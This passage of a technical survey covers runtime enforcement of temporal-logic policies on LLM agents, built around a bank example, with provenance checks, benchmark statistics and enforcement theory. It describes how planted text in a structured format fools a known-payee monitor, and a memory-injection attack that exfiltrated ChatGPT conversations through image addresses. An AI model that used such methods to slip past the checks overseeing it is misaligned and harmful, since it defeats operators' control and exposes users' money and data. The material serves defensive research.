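Even if every account had exactly one permanent name, the enforcer would still have to decide which names to trust. P2 does this with known_payee. Kekatos and colleagues implement the predicate with a text pattern: an account number becomes known if it appeared earlier as the value of a structured field for the sender or recipient of a payment. A mention in running text doesn't count. They define a similar predicate for email, known_contact, which holds for addresses that appeared in a directory field of an earlier tool result, for example as a contact or a meeting participant. The corresponding policy is

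□ ∀r. send(r) → ♦ known_contact(r)

They fixed both patterns before looking at any attacker's address or any run's outcome. The table adds the workspace results to the banking figures given earlier. In each suite, the broader rule flags every action of the same class.

| Suite | Rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| banking | any financial action | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
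| banking | transfers to unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| workspace | any export | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| workspace | emails to unknown contacts | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

In the workspace suite, the narrower rule also detects somewhat less and raises fewer false alarms, but the improvement is only two runs. In banking, the 95% intervals for the two benign rates (26.7% to 62.9% and 11.5% to 43.4%) overlap widely.

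Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled the benign runs of all the models and applied McNemar's test, which compares two rules on the same cases by counting the cases where they disagree. The known-payee rule removed 75 alarms on 700 banking runs (p = 5.3 × 10⁻²³), and the known-contact rule removed 37 on 1,376 workspace runs (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹).

These p-values are not very informative because they assume each disagreement was equally likely to go either way. Neither of the narrower rules could have added an alarm, so every disagreement had to go in their favour. The 700 banking runs also appear to repeat the same tasks many times, since they come from 28 combinations of model and defence, an average of 25 runs each. The size of the reduction is more informative, at about 11 percentage points in banking and 3 in the workspace suite. The banking rate fell for 20 of the 22 models without a defence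 and stayed the same for the other two, so the reduction isn't due to a few models.

The benefit is smaller when an enforcer runs several rules at once, as a deployed one would, because many benign runs also trigger one of the other rules. With all five risk classes active on the pooled banking and workspace runs, adding both provenance conditions lowered the share of benign runs with an alarm from 40.8% to 32.4%, while detection fell from 80.6% to 79.6%.

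### Fields that outsiders can fill

The known-payee rule catches these attacks because its predicate reads only structured fields, and the attackers' account numbers appeared in free text. But the monitor recognises a structured field by the form of the text, and an outsider can write text in that form. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by taking the recorded runs of successful attacks that their rules had flagged, adding text that an outsider could have written, and evaluating the rule again. The attacker's account became a known payee in 379 of 403 banking runs (94.0%), and the attacker's address became a known contact in 201 of 203 workspace runs (99.0%).

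The agent made the same calls as before, so this attack works on the monitor without deceiving the model any further. Because P2's "once" has no time limit, the false entry never expires.

An account number in a different format had no effect, because the pattern doesn't normalise its input. The bank shouldn't count this as protection, since an attacker can use the expected format. The same strictness would also exclude a genuine supplier whose number appears on a statement in groups of four.

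Other defences make a similar assumption. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes Tool-Guard, a checker in which a language model looks for suspicious arguments. The model is instructed not to treat a recipient as suspicious if it appears in the results of earlier tool calls. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) addresses a harder case. A user might ask an agent to pay the bills listed in a file where an attacker has put a different account number. The payee comes from the file in both the honest and the attacked run, so the provenance pattern is the same. Agent-Sentry has a language model judge whether the value came from the expected part of the file.

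### Binding a value to a lookup

It may seem enough to accept only values from tool results. This doesn't help, because planted text can itself arrive in the form of a tool result. The known_contact predicate already had this restriction, and the added text still reversed 99% of the verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues instead require that the value answer a lookup the agent itself issued:

known(p) ↔ ∃t. previous (lookup(t) ∧ next result(t, p))

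The formula holds at time-point i if lookup t occurs at time-point i − 1 and its result, which contains p, occurs at i. The "once" in P2 then checks whether there was such a time-point in the past. Since "next" requires the result to follow directly, the formula fails to match a lookup with its result if the map records another event between them. Using the call identifiers from the agent loop is more robust, since the map can emit known_payee(p) only for results whose identifier belongs to a lookup.

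With the new predicate, the same added text reversed none of the verdicts in either suite. The rules still flagged 403 of 576 successful banking attacks and 203 of 518 successful workspace attacks, and they fired on 6 and 5 benign runs, as before. The old and new predicates gave identical rates on runs without the added text, so a benchmark without this kind of attack would have given no reason to prefer either one.

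The fall to 0% is not very surprising, because the new predicate excludes messages that answer no outstanding lookup, which is how Kekatos and colleagues describe the planted text. They claim success only against the attacks they tested. An attacker who can forge a matching lookup call, or who has compromised the tool that answers it, can still add a payee.

A weaker attacker may succeed if the map is carelessly written. The subject line in the *PROVISO* case belonged to a transaction record, so it could reach the agent in the result of a genuine lookup. The bank's map avoids this problem by reading only the counterparty field, but anyone who sends the customer a small payment still becomes a counterparty. P2 is safer if only accounts the customer has already paid count as known.

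Kekatos and colleagues propose three further conditions: a trusted contact must predate the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee needs explicit confirmation. They could not test these because the benchmarks don't record the necessary fields.

### A different standard for each argument

Origin matters more for some arguments than others. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss, the page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. FORGE's dependency graph records influence between whole events, so by itself it shows only that the email depends on the page. PACT, the monitor in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), tracks the origin of each value separately.

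Every value in PACT has a set of origins and a trust level. The levels, from highest to lowest, are trusted constants, the user, tool outputs and external content. When the agent combines two values, the result takes the union of their origins and the lower of their trust levels, so processing alone never makes a value more trustworthy. Each argument has a role, such as target, command or content, which sets its minimum trust level and forbidden origins. External text can therefore fill the body of an email but not its recipient field. In the bank's case, the payee would be a target and the subject line would be content.

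These rules work only if the labels are correct, and a language model returns plain text without a record of its sources. PACT infers origin by matching strings, applying heuristics and, in unclear cases, querying another model. On 20 real tools, it identified 77.4% of the origins and 87.1% of the roles correctly. With perfect labels, it blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate task in the diagnostic tests by Fan and colleagues. With inferred labels on AgentDojo, it reached 100% security for the three strongest models, but utility was only 38.1% to 46.4%. When PACT is unsure, it uses the less trusted label, which protects the user but blocks some legitimate tasks.

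### Value matching in ContrAgent

ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, infers origin by string comparison alone. It treats a call's target as untrusted if the target's normalised value, or a domain within it, appears in a tool output but not in the user's message. The checker blocks a call with side effects if its target is untrusted and outside a set of targets that are legitimate for the task.

They replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 models and counted an attack as stopped once the checker blocked a call. The pooled attack success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. For GPT-4o under the benchmark's main attack, the success rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed only one fewer legitimate task than it did without the checker. A replay can't show whether a live agent would have tried something else after the block.

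The set of legitimate targets probably accounts for much of the low false-positive rate. Xiao and colleagues built it from the side effects in each task's reference solution and the default contents of the test environment, without using any knowledge of the attacks. A bank, however, doesn't have a reference solution for each customer's request. The known-payee rule did not use this information, so its 24.0% rate of alarms on benign runs is not directly comparable with ContrAgent's 0.8%. Xiao and colleagues also report a version with 1.7% attack success, but they derived its rules from the same attacks they tested it on and treat the figure only as a diagnostic.

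Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so no policy on tool calls could have prevented them. Some only diverted the agent from its task, and others made it put the attacker's text in its answer. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values. If this split applies to the pooled 5.3%, only about one percentage point of it came from harmful tool calls. Because ContrAgent relies on string matching, it also loses track of a value if the model rewrites it, but these figures don't isolate the effect of that weakness.

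### Trusted values that the user did not choose

A tool call with legitimate arguments can be harmful even without an attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. An origin check accepts the address because the directory is a trusted source. Ameur and colleagues built 50 test cases in which the wrong value came from trusted internal material. A checker that used only origin let all 50 calls through. IntentFlow, which also compares the value with the user's request, blocked all 50 and allowed the 50 legitimate tasks in the same test.

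These results assume that the checker has a correct description of the user's intent. Ameur and colleagues supplied one for each task, whereas a deployed system would have to extract it from the request. In a separate test on endpoints, IntentFlow again blocked every attack but completed only 14 of 30 legitimate tasks. It completed 28 when it asked a simulated user about the endpoints it couldn't resolve, but that user always answered correctly.

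P2 has the same gap as the provenance-only checker. If the agent confuses two suppliers and pays the wrong one, P2 still holds because both are known payees. P1 catches the mistake if the approval event names the supplier the customer had in mind.

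## Suppressible, causable and only-observable events in enforcement theory

An enforcer with an accurate trace can detect that a transfer lacks an approval, but it can act on this only if it has some control over the transfer or the approval. Enforcement theory defines this control by sorting event names into sets, and characterizes the policies that the enforcer can uphold as a result.

### From halting a program to causing events

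In 2000 Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a program and terminate it just before an action that would violate a policy. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2012) summarises his main result, which is that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant. P1 is an example, since nothing after an unapproved transfer can make the trace comply.

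Later models gave the monitor less drastic options than ending a customer's whole session over one bad transfer. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's edit automata can drop an action, insert one, or hold several back before deciding. Basin and colleagues object that it is unclear how an edit automaton would interact with a running system. Ligatti and Reddy's mandatory-result automata specify this interaction. They receive a request from the program, may consult the platform that executes it, and send a result back. A checker between a language model and its tools is in much the same position.

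All of these models assumed that the monitor could prevent any action. Basin and colleagues dropped this assumption and separated controllable actions from those a monitor can only observe. A clock tick is only observable because no program can stop time. They illustrate the difference with two policies:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can block the logins that follow.
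- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. The violation happens when the clock ticks once too often, and the monitor can't prevent that.

Both are safety properties, but only the first is enforceable by a monitor that stops things. The general condition is short. Let K be the set of finite traces that the policy permits, including all their beginnings, let O be the set of only-observable actions, and let U be the set of traces that can occur at all. Then the policy must satisfy

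K·O ∩ U ⊆ K

An action that the monitor can't prevent must never turn a permitted trace into a forbidden one. Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable in their setting exactly when it satisfies a version of safety with this restriction, it permits the empty trace, and a computer can decide whether any given beginning of a trace is permitted.

Control theorists had used nearly the same condition since the 1980s. In the supervisory control theory of Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham, a supervisor can disable some events of a plant, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as the machine breaking down. A specification is controllable if no uncontrollable event the plant can produce violates it. Here the plant corresponds to the agent with its tools, and the supervisor to the enforcer.

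P3, which requires a freeze within 24 hours of a dispute, has the same form as the delivery policy, so an enforcer must be able to cause events to uphold it. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) gave enforcers this power for policies that quantify over data, but its tool, EnfPoly, acts only when the system reports something. WhyEnf, the 2024 tool of Hublet and colleagues, is to their knowledge the first enforcer for first-order policies that can also act before a deadline without waiting for a report from the system. *On first-order runtime enforcement of branching-time properties* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2023) uses a different logic, which describes what a system could do as well as what it did, and proves that suppression alone is enough to enforce a class of safety formulas. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order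 Branching-Time Properties* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2023) covers a system's inputs as well as its outputs.

### Three sets, three modes and two kinds of command

The model behind WhyEnf consists of a system, an enforcer and an environment that the enforcer can't control. The system reports sets of events to the enforcer and carries out the commands it gets back. If E is the set of all event names, the model divides it as follows:

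- **S** contains the suppressible events. The enforcer can instruct the system not to perform the corresponding actions.
- **C** contains the causable events. The enforcer can instruct the system to perform the corresponding actions.
- **O** = E \ (S ∪ C) contains the only-observable events.

For the bank, suppose that S = {transfer}, C = {freeze} and O = {approved, known_payee, dispute}. The theory doesn't determine whether a real agent's tools justify this assignment. Hublet and colleagues also assumed their assignment when they tested WhyEnf on the log of a real system. They took data use to be suppressible and data deletion to be causable, but they replayed recorded events, so no live system had to carry out a command.

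Enforcer and system interact in three modes:

| Mode | When | The enforcer receives | The enforcer returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | before the system performs suppressible actions | the set D of their events | RCom(D_C, D_S) |
| 2 | after the system has performed actions that are not suppressible | the set D of their events | RCom(D_C, ∅) |
| 3 | before each tick of the clock | the current time | PCom(D_C) or no command |

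An R-command is a reaction to a report. It names a set D_C of causable events to add and a set D_S of suppressible events to remove, where D_S must be a subset of D. A P-command is proactive and can only add events. After an R-command, the system performs the actions for the events in

(D \ D_S) ∪ D_C

and this set, not the one that the system first reported, becomes part of the trace.

Suppose the customer approved a payment of 200 to A, and an hour later the system reports D = {transfer(A, 200), transfer(B, 200)} in mode 1. To uphold P1, the enforcer returns an R-command with D_S = {transfer(B, 200)} and D_C = ∅. The enforced set is {transfer(A, 200)}, so only the approved payment goes through.

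P3 involves the other two modes. For the earlier example of a dispute at hour 5, here about transaction 7, the exchange runs as follows if the clock ticks once an hour:

| Hour | Report | Time left for the freeze | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | dispute(7) | 24 hours | RCom(∅, ∅) |
| 5 to 28, before each tick | none | 24 hours, falling to 1 | none |
| 29, before the tick | none | 0 hours | PCom({freeze(7)}) |

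The enforcer stores the duty as an obligation and shortens its interval as time passes. At hour 29 it can't delay the freeze any further, so it inserts a new time-point containing freeze(7). If the bank's staff had frozen the transaction earlier, the enforcer would not have needed to act. This strategy interferes as little as possible, but it leaves a disputed transaction unfrozen for a full day. A bank that wants a faster freeze has to write a shorter interval into the policy.

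### Soundness, transparency and enforceability

An enforcer is formally a set of states, an initial state and a computable function. The function takes the trace so far, the current state and either a new report or a clock tick, and returns a command and the next state. Applied along a whole trace σ, an enforcer E produces the enforced trace E(σ). Let P be a property, that is, the set of infinite traces that obey a policy. Hublet and colleagues then define:

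- E is sound for P if E(σ) ∈ P for every infinite trace σ.
- E is transparent for P if E(σ) = σ for every σ ∈ P.
- P is enforceable if a sound enforcer for P exists.

This definition of enforceability doesn't require transparency. An enforcer that suppresses every transfer is sound for P1, although it also stops the payments that the customer approved. Under the stricter definitions of 2012 and 2022, a policy was enforceable only if an enforcer could uphold it without disturbing compliant traces. The weaker definition admits some policies that aren't safety properties, but Hublet and colleagues also prove that no such policy has a transparent enforcer.

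### The typing rules

WhyEnf uses a type system to check whether an enforcer can uphold a formula. The type system is a set of rules that label a formula according to the labels of its parts. The label C means that the enforcer can make the formula true, and S means that the enforcer can make it false. The same letters name the sets of causable and suppressible events because a single event is the simplest case.

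The rules depend on a context Γ, which assigns C or S to each event name the enforcer will use. The notation Γ ⊢ φ : C means the enforcer can make φ true by causing only events that Γ maps to C and suppressing only events that Γ maps to S. The enforceable fragment, EMFOTL, contains every formula that has the label C under some Γ.

| Formula | Label C (can be made true) if | Label S (can be made false) if |
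|---|---|---|
| e(t₁, …, tₙ) | e is causable and Γ(e) = C | e is suppressible and Γ(e) = S |
| ¬φ | φ has label S | φ has label C |
| φ ∧ ψ | both parts have label C | either part has label S |
| ∃x. φ | φ has label C | φ has label S and x is past-guarded in φ |
| φ S_I ψ | ψ has label C and I contains 0 | φ has label S, and so does ψ if I contains 0 |
| φ U_I ψ | I is bounded, ψ has label C, and φ has label C or I starts at 0 | ψ has label S |
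| next_I φ | φ has label C and I = [0, b) with b > 0 | φ has label S |
| previous_I φ | never | never |

The constant ⊤ has label C, and its negation ⊥ has label S.

The rules for "since" and "previous" reflect that the enforcer can't change the past. It can make "ψ happened within the last day" true only by causing ψ now, so the interval has to include the present. It can't change whether something happened at the previous time-point.

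An enforcer can make the "until" formula φ U ψ false by suppressing ψ forever, even if the interval has no end. To make the formula true, it needs a deadline, because otherwise it could put ψ off indefinitely.

Γ gives each event name only one label. This excludes contradictions such as e ∧ ¬e, which would require the enforcer to cause and suppress the same event. It also reveals some conflicts between policies. Suppose the bank adds a rule that nobody may freeze a salary payment. P3 requires Γ(freeze) = C and the new rule requires Γ(freeze) = S, so no single Γ works for both. The two policies would indeed conflict if a customer disputed a salary payment. However, the restriction can also reject policies that never conflict, and Hublet and colleagues list a finer treatment of events that need both labels as future work.

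### Deriving P1 step by step

The rules cover only the basic operators, so P1 has to be written without "always", "for all", "if … then" and "once":

¬(⊤ U ∃p. ∃a. (transfer(p, a) ∧ ¬(⊤ S[0,24h] approved(p, a))))

This means that there is never a time-point at which some amount a goes to some payee p without an approval from the last 24 hours. The part after the first ∃ describes a violation, and the enforcer's task is to keep it false. With Γ = {transfer ↦ S}, the derivation runs from the inside out:

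1. **Event.** The name transfer belongs to the set S, and Γ maps it to S, so transfer(p, a) has label S.
2. **Conjunction.** One part with label S is enough, because a conjunction is false as soon as one part is. The conjunction therefore has label S, and the approval needs no label at all.
3. **Existential quantifiers.** ∃a and ∃p keep the label S if a and p are past-guarded, which they are, for the reason given below.
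4. **Until.** The formula after U has label S, so the whole "until" formula does too. The missing time bound doesn't matter here.
5. **Negation.** The negation of a formula with label S has label C, so P1 is in the enforceable fragment.

Past-guardedness is needed because, to falsify "there is a payee such that …", the enforcer must falsify the condition for every payee who satisfies it. A variable x is past-guarded in φ if every value of x that makes φ true either appears in φ as a constant or has already occurred as an argument in the trace. A trace contains finitely many values at any time, so the enforcer has a finite list to check.

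In P1, transfer(p, a) guards both variables because any pair that satisfies the conjunction must occur in a transfer. The second half of the conjunction can't guard them, for the same reason that MonPoly rejects it on its own.

The condition also excludes formulas whose values become known only when it is too late to act on them, and policies such as □ ∀t. freeze(t), which would require the enforcer to freeze every conceivable transaction. P3 avoids this because dispute(t) restricts t to transactions that a customer has contested. An event can guard a variable even if the enforcer has no control over the event.

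At run time, the enforcer follows the same derivation from the outside in. To make the negation true, it has to keep the "until" formula false, so at every time-point it checks the pairs that occur in the trace and suppresses the transfers of those that violate P1. P2 has the same derivation with known_payee in place of the approval.

*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima et al., 2025) presents EnfGuard, which extends the rules to let bindings, such as the definition of large(p, a) in the relaxed version of P1. EnfGuard first types the definition, which has label S because it is a conjunction containing transfer(p, a). The policy can then treat large(p, a) as suppressible, and large(p, a) inherits the definition's guards for p and a. A variable that occurs only inside a function, such as a in euros(a), would have no guard, because a function's inputs may not be computable from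 its output.

Functions can also make the enforcer cause events endlessly if they compute the arguments of those events. For example, if a policy requires each notice n to come with a notice n + 1, the first notice would make the enforcer send infinitely many. Hublet and colleagues therefore restrict which functions may supply the arguments of caused events. EnfGuard supported all 39 policies in their six benchmarks, compared with 17 for WhyEnf and 7 for EnfPoly, and it kept up with the recorded events for all but one policy.

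### How P1 and P3 lose their typing

Suppose the bank's payments run on another company's server, and the enforcer observes a transfer only after it has happened. Then transfer belongs to O, and step 1 of the derivation fails.

The conjunction rule also allows the enforcer to falsify the other half, ¬(⊤ S[0,24h] approved(p, a)), by making "approved within the last 24 hours" true. The interval includes the present, so the rule for "since" would permit this if approved were causable. But approved also belongs to O, so this option fails too. No other rule applies, so P1 has no typing.

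In this case the policy is unenforceable. If an unapproved transfer appears in the trace, the enforcer can neither remove the transfer nor add the approval, so the trace violates P1. Hublet and colleagues describe the same situation for their data-protection rule on consent. If data use were only observable, WhyEnf's type checker would reject the rule and suggest making either data use suppressible or one of the permitting events, such as consent, causable.

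P3 in the basic operators is

¬(⊤ U ∃t. (dispute(t) ∧ ¬(⊤ U[0,24h] freeze(t))))

Here the label comes from the second half of the conjunction. With Γ = {freeze ↦ C}, freeze(t) has label C. The inner "until" also has label C, because its interval starts at 0 and ends after 24 hours. The negation of this "until" has label S, and so does the conjunction. The rest of the derivation is the same as for P1, with dispute(t) as the guard for t.

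If freeze is only observable, this derivation fails at the first step. The enforcer can't suppress dispute either, so it could only observe the deadline passing, as in the delivery example from 2012.

If freeze is causable but P3 has no deadline, the rule for "until" fails. The bank can instead add any finite deadline and enforce the resulting stricter policy. This is sound for the original policy but not transparent, because the enforcer would cause a freeze at the deadline even when the bank's staff were going to freeze the transaction a day later.

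### What the typing leaves undecided

Hublet and colleagues prove that their algorithm is a sound enforcer for every formula in EMFOTL, so a typing is sufficient for enforceability, but it isn't necessary. For example, the formula □ ∀t. (dispute(t) ∨ ¬dispute(t)) is true on every trace, so an enforcer upholds it by doing nothing. Yet the formula has no typing, because dispute is labelled neither suppressible nor causable.

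A new rule could cover this example, but no set of rules that a computer can check will cover exactly the enforceable formulas. In 2022, Hublet and colleagues proved that enforceability is undecidable even for policies of the form □φ in which φ doesn't depend on the future. Their proof requires a suppressible event with at least two arguments and an only-observable event, which in the bank example are transfer and dispute. It relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order formula is always true.

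For the same class of policies, they also give an exact characterisation. It uses a fragment called guarded MFOTL:

ψ ::= ⊥ | s(t₁, …, tₙ) | ¬c(t₁, …, tₙ) | ψ ∧ φ | ψ ∨ ψ | ∃x. ψ

Here s is a suppressible event, c is a causable event, φ is any MFOTL formula and ψ describes a violation. In this grammar, every violation involves either the presence of an event that the enforcer can suppress or the absence of one that it can cause, so the enforcer can always undo it. By the theorem, □φ is enforceable if and only if it is equivalent to □¬ψ for some ψ in this fragment.

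The formula for a violation of P1, ∃p. ∃a. (transfer(p, a) ∧ ¬♦[0,24h] approved(p, a)), already has the required form. Other policies may need rewriting first, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a suitable rewriting exists. The theorem doesn't cover P3, because P3 depends on the future.

The two results also use different models. The 2022 model allows infinitely many events at a single time-point, as long as finite automata can describe them. The policy that freezes every conceivable transaction is therefore enforceable under the theorem, but past-guardedness excludes it from EMFOTL. EnfPoly works only with finite sets of events. For a bank that wants to run an enforcer, the typing is the more useful test, and if a formula fails it, the bank has reason to re-examine the formula before giving up on the policy.

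### Typings that are useless in practice

A typing shows that the enforcer can uphold the policy, but the way it does so may not be acceptable to the bank. P1 has its typing because the enforcer can suppress transfers, and the derivation does not depend on approvals. If the abstraction map produces no approved events, P1 keeps its typing and the enforcer blocks every transfer. The enforcer is still sound and even transparent, because a trace without approvals obeys P1 only if it contains no transfers. This would happen on the AgentDojo runs, which contain no approvals.

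Conditions on the future can have the same result even with a perfect map. Suppose the bank allows a transfer only if the payee confirms receipt within 24 hours:

□ ∀p,a. transfer(p, a) → ♢[0,24h] confirmed(p, a)

The `confirmed` event is only observable, but the policy has a typing because `transfer` is suppressible. When the agent requests a transfer, the enforcer can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. In such cases, WhyEnf's algorithm suppresses the event unless the condition already holds. Since a payee can't confirm money that hasn't arrived, the enforcer would suppress every transfer.

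The bank can repair this policy by adding an action that the enforcer controls. If the bank can reverse payments, the policy could require that, within 24 hours, either the payee confirms the transfer or the bank reverses it. The enforcer can then let the payment through, wait for the confirmation, and order the reversal at the deadline if none has come. But transfer is still suppressible, so the old typing, which blocks every payment, remains available. The bank therefore needs to check which derivation its enforcer follows, as well as whether one exists.

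Causing events can be just as unhelpful. If the bank declared approved to be causable, P1 would have a typing even if transfers could not be stopped, because the enforcer could add the missing approval itself. If dispute were suppressible, the enforcer could uphold P3 by discarding the customer's complaint. The bank can prevent both by declaring these events only observable, even if its software can create or delete the records.

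The enforcer also has to choose the arguments of the events it causes. For freeze(t), it copies t from the dispute. But suppose the bank requires some officer o to take on each dispute within a day, so the policy contains ∃o. assign(t, o). The rule for the existential quantifier lets the enforcer pick any value, and the published algorithm of Hublet and colleagues picks 0. The policy then holds on the trace, even if the bank has no officer with that number. Aceto and colleagues warn about such default values, and say that enforcers that only suppress are easier to build partly because it is difficult to find the right data for an inserted event.

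## Deciding which actions of a real agent can be stopped

The typing rules take the sets of suppressible and causable events as given. If a bank declares transfers suppressible but its payments leave before the enforcer responds, WhyEnf still accepts P1, but the soundness proof doesn't apply to the bank's real system. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, a study of how to formalise the EU's data-protection regulation, therefore treat these declarations as a separate requirement. The system must report every action that has an observable event and, on command, hold back the actions behind suppressible events and carry out those behind causable events. WhyEnf can check whether a policy is enforceable under given declarations, but a technical expert has to judge whether the declarations are true. Hublet et al. consider the most convincing evidence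 to be working code that reports the events and executes the enforcer's commands.

### Four questions about each event

The expert can settle most cases by asking four questions about an event and the effect behind it:

1. Does the agent's software ask the enforcer before the effect happens?
2. Does the effect wait for the enforcer's answer?
3. Can the agent reach the same effect by a route on which nobody asks the enforcer?
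4. Can the enforcer perform the action itself, without the model?

An event is suppressible if the software checks with the enforcer before the action takes effect, holds the action until the enforcer decides, and leaves the agent no other way to produce the same effect. An event is causable if the enforcer can perform the action itself. Some events are both. An event that is neither is at most observable. If the enforcer doesn't detect it, the event never enters the trace, and a policy that mentions it gives meaningless verdicts.

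The questions apply to events, not tools. When the map turns both `send_money` and a tool for scheduled payments into transfer events, transfer is suppressible only if the enforcer can stop both tools. A bank that can stop only one of them should give the two kinds of payment different event names. It can then enforce P1 on the payments it can stop and monitor the others.

For a tool that runs in the bank's own application, the first two answers are easy to arrange. The application receives the model's request, consults the enforcer, and runs the function only if the enforcer allows it. The wait can be short. With 32 agents running at once, Palumbo and colleagues measured a median decision time of 0.72 milliseconds for FORGE, timed from the agent's code. The question about other routes is usually harder, and for the bank the answer depends mostly on `run_command`.

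Xiao and colleagues also sort ContrAgent's predicates by control, according to whether the agent or its environment decides them. The agent decides which tools it calls and with which arguments. The environment, which includes other agents, decides the results, the user's input and the permissions. This division helps assign responsibility for a violation, but it doesn't determine what an enforcer can stop. An enforcer placed in front of another agent's tools can block that agent's calls, even though they belong to the environment.

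### Hooks that refuse and hooks that report

Developers often use a framework, a library that runs the agent loop. Most frameworks have hooks, points in the loop where the developer can insert code. Some hooks can block a call, and others only report that a call took place.

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) attaches a rule checker to LangChain, a widely used framework, at three steps: before a tool runs, after it returns an observation, and when the agent finishes its task. Only the check before the tool runs can prevent the tool's effect. The paper uses LangChain 0.3.13, from late 2024, so a developer with a newer version has to locate these steps again. In Anthropic's 2025 documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, code attached to the `PreToolUse` hook can likewise deny a call, while code attached to `PostToolUse` runs after the tool has finished.

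A check can also start before a tool call but finish too late to stop it. According to OpenAI's 2025 documentation for its Agents SDK, a check on the user's input runs alongside the agent by default, so the agent may already have used tools when the check fails. The developer can make the agent wait for the check instead.

In FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues wrap the function that dispatches tool calls in LangChain, langroid and Google's ADK, so FORGE doesn't depend on the frameworks' hooks. The wrapper suspends each call, queries the monitor, and continues only if the monitor permits the call. Supporting a new framework requires finding its dispatch function.

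Documentation changes quickly, so a bank should probably test the version of the framework it uses. It can install a hook that refuses everything, have the agent call a tool that writes a file, and check whether the file exists. It should repeat the test with the enforcer switched off. If the framework runs the tool whenever the hook crashes or times out, it holds tool calls for the enforcer's decision only while the enforcer is working.

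### What a tool's annotations promise

Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a server describes its tools to an agent's application and runs them on request. Someone other than the bank may operate that server. The 2025 editions of the protocol let the server attach annotations to each tool. The operator can use `readOnlyHint` to claim that a tool doesn't modify its environment, and `destructiveHint` to indicate whether a tool that does modify things may delete or overwrite them, or only add to them. If the operator gives no annotations, the defaults are that the tool may modify its environment and may delete or overwrite things in it.

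As the names suggest, these are only hints, and nobody but the server's operator vouches for them. The protocol's specification doesn't guarantee that they describe the tool correctly, and it warns applications against basing decisions about tool use on annotations from servers they don't trust.

An annotation also leaves all four questions open, because it describes what a tool does, not whether a call to it waits for the enforcer. If the bank's own application sends the requests to the MCP server, the application can hold back any of them, regardless of the annotation. If the model provider's servers connect to the MCP server directly, the bank may learn of a call only after it has happened.

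Annotations can still help the person who writes the abstraction map decide which tools to examine first, but using them to skip the check is dangerous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, generally places tools outside the trusted computing base, the part of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. A bank that lets every "read-only" call through unchecked adds the server's operator to that base, because one false annotation is then enough to get a payment past the enforcer.

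### Tools that run elsewhere

Tools that the model provider runs, such as Anthropic's web search, fail the first question, so their calls are only observable.

The bank does have a coarser form of control, because the application sends the list of tools with every request to the model. The application can leave out web search from the start or stop offering it partway through a session. For example, it could enforce a rule against searching the web with account data in the context by removing the tool after the agent has read a customer's transactions. But the application has to decide before the model writes a query, so the decision can't depend on the query, and the model may search several times within one request. The suppressible event is therefore the offer of the tool, and the enforcer's policy should refer to that offer.

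When the main agent delegates part of a task to a sub-agent, whether the sub-agent's calls can be suppressed depends on where it runs. If its tool calls pass through the same enforcer, they are as suppressible as the main agent's. Palumbo and colleagues tested this with their FDA policy on MALADE, a system of several agents that assess the side effects of drugs. In 15 trials, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries without FORGE and none with it, and all 15 final answers were correct in both conditions. FORGE blocked 40 attempts because each delegation starts a new session, which requires a new approval under the policy.

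If another company runs the sub-agent, the bank's enforcer can observe only the message that delegates the task. It can block this message, but it can't block only the harmful actions that might follow from it. A bank could reasonably refuse to give such a sub-agent any means of payment.

### Messages to and from the customer

The customer's messages are only observable, because the application can keep a message from the model but can't stop the customer from writing it. Aceto and colleagues point out that, in general, a system may control when it accepts an input, for example by opening a port, but its environment chooses the content. Once the bank receives a dispute about transaction 7, P3 requires a freeze whether or not the model reads it.

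The model's reply to the customer is suppressible if the application holds back the complete text until the enforcer has checked it. Many chat applications instead show the reply word by word as the model produces it, so the customer may read an account number before the enforcer has seen the whole sentence. Checking the reply in smaller pieces shortens the wait, but the enforcer can't apply a policy about the whole reply until the reply is complete.

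Text can also have effects beyond the person who reads it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS application where a malicious document or website planted an instruction in the application's long-term memory. From then on, the application loaded invisible images whose web addresses contained the user's conversations, which sent the conversations to the attacker's server. A checker that reads only tool calls wouldn't detect this. The bank's application should check replies for such addresses or not load remote images at all.

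The attacks that FORGE missed on AgentDojo also succeeded through the agent's reply. Palumbo and colleagues ran GPT-4o with AgentDojo's own defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool outputs. With this defence alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded, and adding FORGE's provenance policy lowered the rate to 0.9%. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the harmful call. When Palumbo and colleagues counted attacks whose calls were fully blocked as failures, the rate was 0.2%. The remaining successes were all in the agent's final text, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

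### Withholding a result

ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, checks tool calls before they run. It can also suppress a tool's response that violates a contract's assumption, but this does not undo the call's effects.

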